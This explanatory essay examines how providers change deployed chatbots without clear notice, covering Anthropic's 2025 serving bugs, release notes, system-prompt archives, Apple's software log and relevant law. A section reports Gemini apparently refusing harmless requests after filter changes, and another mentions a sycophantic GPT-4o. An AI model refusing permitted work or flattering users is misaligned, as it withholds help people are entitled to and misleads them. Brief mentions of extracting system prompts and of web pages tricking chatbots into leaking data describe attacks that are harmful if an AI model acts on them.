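The 2026 changes all began with a decision by someone at Anthropic. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve the models had made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

The longest-running fault sent some short Sonnet 4 conversations to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. This was an accident, unlike ChatGPT's deliberate rerouting of sensitive messages that September. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Changes to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. If each request had been misrouted independently, somebody sending 100 requests at the lower rate would have had a 55 percent chance of at least one going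 to the wrong server. At the higher rate, somebody sending ten requests would have had an 83 percent chance.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes raised the probability of tokens that should have been very unlikely, so words in another language or obvious syntax errors could appear in answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

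The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip. Before choosing each token, the server used a fast, approximate method to pick out the most probable candidates. A hidden error in the compiler made this method return wrong results on TPUs. According to InfoQ, the fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how slowly the extent of the faults became clear. In a notice on September 9, Anthropic dated the first bug from August 5 to September 4 and said its impact had increased from August 29. It listed only two bugs and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the affected models. It published the full explanation on September 17, 43 days after the first bug began.

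Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and has strict standards for making them equivalent, so the same weights and prompt should give answers of the same quality everywhere. For several weeks, the quality differed depending on where Claude ran, although nobody had decided to change how it behaved.

### What a log would have recorded

| Change or fault | Entry in a configuration log? | What a readable log would have added |
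|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Yes | "High" replaced by "medium" |
| Deletion of reasoning | Yes, as a new build | The code, if Anthropic published it |
| Word limits | Yes | The full line |
| Misrouted requests | Perhaps, for the load-balancing change | A rule that looked harmless |
| Misconfigured servers | Only if the log covered server settings | One altered value |
| Compiler error | Only for whatever update exposed it | Source code that looked correct |

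The effort default would have been the easiest log entry to understand in any of the episodes so far. It would have added little on March 4, since a dialog reaches more people than a log, and most people who saw the dialog left the setting alone. The log would have been more useful for the details. If it had one entry for each group of customers, a Max subscriber who read on April 23 that Anthropic had reversed the change on April 7 could have seen that this wasn't true for Max.

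Something close to a readable log already existed for the word limits. Claude Code's prompts are part of the program users download, and the software company Piebald (2026) extracts them within minutes of each release and lists what changed. Its list covers 216 versions, from the fall of 2025 to June 2026, so anyone could have read the new line on the day it shipped. The official changelog has 36 items for that day, across two releases, and none mentions the line. When Anthropic removed the line, *Claude Code Digest* (2026), a newsletter about the program, described the release as entirely about startup speed and memory.

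Reading the line would not have revealed its harm. Anthropic's engineers had missed the harm after weeks of tests, and the blogger who saw the line early recommended it. A suspicious outsider could have compared the two prompts, but would have needed thousands of runs to see a 3 percent drop, and had four days to do them. A readable log could have settled a later dispute. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions about brevity still in the prompt after the announced removal. The phrases he quotes are about being "short and concise" and contain no word counts, so they were probably older lines that Anthropic had never promised to remove.

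A configuration log would have recorded the context bug as a new digest for the program, one of many, since the changelog lists 38 releases between March 4 and April 18. Publishing the code would hardly have helped. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated reviewer, Opus 4.6 didn't find the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, but Anthropic released that model three weeks after the bug shipped. Anthropic also already knew the change was faulty when it ran the test, and it hasn't said how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

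A plain description of the change's purpose would have been more useful than the code. The changelog has no entry for the change or its fix. It does mention a new prompt that suggests clearing the conversation after a 75-minute break and, on April 10, a fix for a different bug that also made resumed sessions lose context. A reader could easily have blamed one of these instead. If a March 26 entry had read "clears old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity", people whose sessions were losing context would have known to start a new one and see whether the problem went away.

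Developers like those at AMD would probably have used such a log. They had two months of transcripts and were already matching them against dates, but they had to guess what had changed. Log entries for adaptive thinking on February 9 and for the hidden reasoning in March would have separated two changes that their analysis conflated. The official changelog apparently recorded the March change on April 1, about three weeks after the reasoning had disappeared from their transcripts.

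The faults of 2025 show the limits of a configuration log, which records what a provider sets, because the servers did not behave as set. An entry for load balancing in late August would have shown only where requests were supposed to go. Signed records for each reply could have exposed the misrouting, but only if they identified the server as well as the model. If software wrote the log automatically, the wrong server setting might have had an entry, but it would have looked like routine maintenance to anyone who didn't know the correct value.

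Even an enforced log with signed evidence from the hardware would not have revealed the compiler error. The evidence would have correctly shown that the approved program was running on the approved weights. To find the error, somebody had to notice that the answers were wrong, or run the same input on two kinds of chip and compare the probabilities.

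## Release notes, published prompts and version names: what providers disclose now

By late 2026, developers like those at AMD could check release notes, published system prompts and dated model names for changes. Each covers only part of the serving configuration, and providers can rewrite most of them.

| Record | What it covers | How soon it appears | Can the provider alter it without trace? |
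|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT release notes | Features, plans and some model changes | Often the same day, sometimes weeks later | Yes |
| OpenAI's dated API snapshots | The weights behind a name | At release | The name is fixed, but the settings around the weights aren't |
| Anthropic's system prompts | The text used in Claude's chat apps | On a date that Anthropic supplies | Yes, unless somebody kept a copy |
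| Google's announcements about Gemini | Features, new models and access limits | Sometimes a few days in advance | Yes |

### OpenAI's release notes

From July through October 2026, OpenAI added about 100 items to ChatGPT's release notes, on 50 days. Most were about features and subscriptions, such as restaurant reservations, sticker packs and a new way to pay in Vietnam. By a rough count, only seven described a change to the model, the routing or the general style of answers in ordinary text chats. These included new default models in August and October, a new fallback model for people who reach their limit, and the end of automatic switching to a reasoning model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

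Some of the seven are hard to interpret. On August 21, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had "a better sense of your local time". OpenAI may have changed the prompt-building code to insert the time, changed a tool, or retrained the model. A configuration log would show which, but the note gives only the intended result.

The release notes also have gaps. The July notes have no entry for the release of GPT-5.6, although an August 6 entry announces an update to it. OpenAI may have recorded the launch on its separate page for model releases. On September 3, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra for a limited set of organizations and promised wider access within days, but no later entry gives the date when that happened. The October 29 entry appears twice.

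Release notes generally leave out tests. In June 2026, according to Digital Today, users believed they had detected a new model inside ChatGPT before OpenAI announced one. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a GPT-5.6 release between June 22 and 28 as high as 89 percent. OpenAI dates the release to July, so the traders were apparently too early, but the users may still have detected a test.

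At the top of its release notes page, OpenAI shows how long ago the page was last updated, but not what changed. The August 25 item on scheduled tasks has the same wording in copies from the next day and two months later, so OpenAI doesn't routinely rewrite its entries. It does sometimes, though, and has changed the message limit in the July 2023 entry.

OpenAI's help page *What to expect when models change* contains no list of changes and no promise of notice. OpenAI acknowledges there that even subtle changes may affect people's work, and it offers crisis resources to people who find a transition upsetting.

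### Names that refer to two models

In August 2026, Plus subscribers who used GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's Chat tab got a different model from those who used GPT-5.6 Sol in Work or Codex, the parts of the product for longer tasks and programming. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls the two models the July and August versions. MacRumors (2026) reported that the update was only for Chat.

That fall, OpenAI again offered different models in Chat than in its other products. It wrote in September that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex were separate from the models in Chat, and in November it released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for the Chat tab. OpenAI disclosed all of this, so none of it was a silent change. But a reviewer who wrote that August that GPT-5.6 Sol was good at summaries had not specified which model they meant.

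Free users rarely choose a model, and their default model changed three times in about five months. GPT-5.3 Instant launched on March 3, when OpenAI told users it would reduce "the cringe", according to Entrepreneur. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it as the default on May 5. GPT-5.6 Luna followed in August and GPT-6 Luna in October.

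Developers can avoid such switches by pinning a snapshot, but they may still not know the full text that the model receives. In an August 2025 entry in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison described sending GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API. It answered with the correct date, which it couldn't have learned in training, so OpenAI must have supplied it. Adding his own system prompt didn't remove the hidden text. Another user extracted what looked like the rest, which included a default wordiness of 3 out of 10. Willison couldn't confirm this part but thought it was probably accurate. If so, OpenAI could make answers longer by raising that number, without changing the snapshot's name.

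OpenAI had introduced a partial remedy in November 2023, a field in API replies called system_fingerprint. It held a short code that OpenAI intended to change whenever the backend configuration did. Developers could use it to notice a change, but they couldn't look up what a code stood for. Unlike a digest, the code was a label that OpenAI assigned, so matching codes didn't prove that the configurations were identical.

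### Anthropic's prompts and Google's announcements

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of Claude's chat apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024 and includes prompt edits for models already in use. On November 19, 2025, Anthropic edited the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to tell Claude that it needn't apologize to people who insult it. Users who noticed Claude apologizing less that week could have found the reason in the archive.

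The archive is one long page, which makes it hard to see what changed between two prompts. In April 2026, Willison had Claude Code split it into a file for each model and save the versions as Git commits, so GitHub would show the differences line by line. He backdated the commits to match the history.

His copy also offers some protection against later edits. If Anthropic changed an old prompt in the archive now, the new text would not match his copy. But any change it made before April would be in both.

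The prompts also leave out much of the configuration. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic released two major features for its apps with no documentation beyond short posts on Twitter, and Willison had to reverse engineer them.

Google announces some changes in advance. In October 2026, it told free users that they would lose access to newer Gemini models, and $4.99 AI Plus subscribers that they would keep only the Flash and Flash Lite models. Walker (2026), in *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*, writes that Google announced this earlier that month and that it took effect on Friday, October 9, so users had at most eight days' notice. In its API documentation, Google promised developers in 2025 that it would email them two weeks before an alias ending in "latest" moved to a new model. Google has given much less detail about changes to how Gemini behaves.

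### ChatGPT starts to swear

In August 2026, many people noticed ChatGPT swearing at odd moments. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes an expletive in a recipe, next to the amount of sliced green onions. Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that the chatbot used the f-word first, in a conversation about an anime series where he had written nothing stronger than "God damn". Some of his colleagues had noticed the swearing too.

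OpenAI declined to comment, and its August release notes have no entry about swearing. That left people with three explanations.

Barlow's explanation was an update to OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), the version of August 18 treats avoiding profanity as a default that the context can override. But Khaberni's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية.. مستخدمون يلاحظون تغيرًا مفاجئًا* (2026), another version of the Business Insider report, appeared that same day and described two weeks of complaints, so the complaints began before that version was published. Publishing a document also doesn't change what runs on the servers. OpenAI may have trained a model on the rule earlier, but in that case we can't use the document's date to determine when the behavior changed.

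Other users thought ChatGPT was imitating them. One Reddit user, quoted in Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, rejected this because he had never sworn at it. Imitation may well explain why some people saw more swearing than others, but not why the swearing increased in August, unless many people started swearing at ChatGPT that month.

The new models are the best explanation for the swearing. Business Insider noted that the swearing roughly coincided with the move to GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the move on August 6 and said only that Luna would become the default "this week". Two weeks before August 18 is August 4, two days before the announcement. The two weeks may be rounded, or some users may have had the new model early as part of a test.

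A digest-only log would have shown the dates for each group of users and whether OpenAI had changed the system prompt at the same time. One user told Business Insider that the swearing was a bit much at first and then seemed to decline. A second log entry around then would probably mean OpenAI had quietly made a correction, while the lack of one would make it more likely that the decline was chance or something particular to her chats.

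Even without a log, someone could have run a rough test by comparing Chat's language with that of Work and Codex, which kept the July versions of both models. The system prompts probably differ too, so a difference in language might not come from the models.

### Gemini refuses harmless requests

The second complaint is much less certain. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026), which an anonymous website published on September 8, reports that Google tightened the Gemini app's safety filters in late August, and that Gemini then refused ordinary fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Users traced the problem to an app version that Google shipped around August 26 with a release note about "the latest advances from our models".

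The article quotes complaints from Google's support forum that people plausibly made, but it isn't a reliable account of what Google did. It dates the same safety report to both August 9 and September 9, and the second date is a day after the article was published. It includes no statement from Google, and no established news outlet appears to have confirmed the August change. *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* (Walker, 2026) asked readers in October whether Gemini was declining, but Walker's own complaints were about misunderstood requests in the car.

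The app's Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in less than two weeks. If this were a plain average of all ratings, the app would have needed new one-star ratings equal to 28 percent of all earlier ones, which isn't credible for such a popular app. The lower figure probably gives extra weight to recent reviews or leaves out older ones. It may reflect unhappy recent reviewers, but we can't tell from it why they were unhappy or how many users were affected.

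The app version may also be irrelevant. Filters like these normally run on the provider's servers, so Google can change them without updating the app. Developers reported similar problems in AI Studio, Google's website for testing its models, which doesn't use the phone app.

Here even a digest-only log would have been useful, provided it covered the filters. An entry for a new filter in late August would have given people a specific claim to test instead of a rumor. If an enforced log had no such entry, users could have looked for another cause, such as a new model that refuses more often by itself. The log would not have shown whether a filter was too strict, so users would still have had to try harmless prompts and count the refusals.

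### Apple's log of server software

Apple already runs something close to an enforced log for Private Cloud Compute, the system it announced in June 2024 to handle Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Apple enters a digest of every production software image in a public append-only log. Each image includes the operating system and the programs that process the requests.

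The check takes place on the user's device:

1. A server sends the device signed evidence, backed by its hardware, of the software it has loaded.
2. The device compares the evidence with the log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a matching entry can read it.

An Apple server running unlogged software can't read users' requests. Apple has also promised to publish the software images for inspection within 90 days of logging them, or sooner if an update replaces them. Users still rely on Apple's software to check Apple's servers, but researchers can examine the software on a phone much more easily than the machines in a data center.

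The design would have caught some of the changes described in earlier sections. If the logged image had included the weights, OpenAI couldn't have served the sycophantic GPT-4o without a new entry. If it had included the system prompt, the person who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have had to add a whole software release to the log. But if the servers had fetched the prompt from a database, the edit would have left the image's digest unchanged.

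Under Apple's design, code upstream of the model, like the code xAI blamed in July 2025, couldn't have added instructions to a request that it couldn't decrypt. But Grok's bot answers public posts, which reach the model from X's servers instead of a user's phone, so no user's device could have refused to send them. Like any configuration log, Apple's design would have missed Anthropic's compiler error and couldn't have shown which model ChatGPT's router chose for a particular reply.

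Apple's approach of logging software images also makes quick repairs harder. OpenAI patched GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night. If the prompt had been part of a logged image, OpenAI would have had to issue the patch as a software release. Each variant in an A/B test would also need its own log entry.

A few other companies have built similar systems. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp, in which the app checks the server's software against a ledger that a third party keeps. Tinfoil, a startup that runs open-weight models on protected hardware, records digests of its software in a public log. Like Apple's system, these are mainly meant to keep anyone from reading users' messages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't known to keep such a log for their main chatbots. The scheme in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* is closer to what users with complaints about a chatbot's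 behavior would need, but it is only a proposal.

### What the law requires

Providers have some legal duties to give notice, and the closest to what a chatbot user might want are in the European Union's directive on digital content, which has applied since 2022. Article 19 covers changes beyond those needed to keep a service in working order. The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it, and the company must tell the consumer about it clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse for the consumer, the company must give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form such as an email, and the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days.

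This seems to cover a retrained model, but the stronger duty applies only if the company knows that a change is harmful. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be an improvement, so it would have had no reason to send a warning. The notice also goes to customers and doesn't create a public record.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. They must give it to regulators on request and share some of it with companies that build on the model, but users don't see it.

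California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large retraining might qualify, but editing a system prompt or lowering a default setting almost certainly wouldn't. None of these laws requires a dated public list of changes to a deployed chatbot.

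### Competitors and attackers

Providers have reasons to keep parts of the configuration private. For example, OpenAI described ChatGPT's study mode, released in July 2025, as custom system instructions written with teachers and other specialists. Since those instructions were most of the feature, competitors could have copied it on the day of release from a log that showed their text.

People who wanted ChatGPT's prompt could get it anyway. Willison asked ChatGPT for the prompt in several ways and got the same text each time, so he was fairly sure it was genuine. OpenAI also publishes the prompts of its Codex programming tool, and Anthropic has published Claude's for more than two years. Keeping a prompt secret mainly hinders ordinary users, who don't know how to extract it or whether to trust the result.

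The risk of helping attackers is a better reason for secrecy. Suppose a provider discovers that some web pages can trick its chatbot into revealing private data, and adds an instruction to avoid such pages until engineers fix the flaw. Publishing the instruction at once would reveal the flaw to attackers before it was fixed. The provider could instead log the instruction's digest immediately and publish the text after the repair, much as Apple allows itself time before releasing an image.

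The timing of tests is also sensitive, and delaying log entries has greater drawbacks here. If a log had shown OpenAI testing new weights on 5 percent of ChatGPT users in June 2026, competitors could have prepared for a launch and Polymarket's traders could have made better-informed bets. OpenAI could hold back entries for tests for 30 days. But if that delay also covered the start of a general rollout, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would not have appeared in the log until almost four weeks after OpenAI withdrew it. A reasonable compromise would be to delay entries for small tests and log general rollouts immediately, although this loses the early warning that test entries might have given.

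### Too many entries

Only about seven in 100 items in OpenAI's release notes are relevant, so important entries can be easy to miss. The entry on local time appeared on the same day as five others, between a new ranking of plugins and faster loading of long conversations. A configuration log would leave out product news such as sticker packs and add all the edits that OpenAI doesn't announce, though nobody outside the company knows how many of those there are.

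The release notes are hard to follow largely because they are written as prose, which users have to read in full to find the changes that affect them. If each log entry named the component that changed and the product it applied to, a free user could follow only the default model and the system prompt for ordinary chats. From July through October 2026, the release notes announced two new default models for free users. Unannounced prompt edits would add to the number of changes to follow, but a program could send users the changed lines as they appeared.

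But sorting by component doesn't show which entries matter. A program could flag unusual wording for people to check, but strange instructions can be harmless. In April 2026, Willison quoted a line from the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". It was presumably there to stop a habit of the model's. Any such program would rank that line above any entry for new weights.
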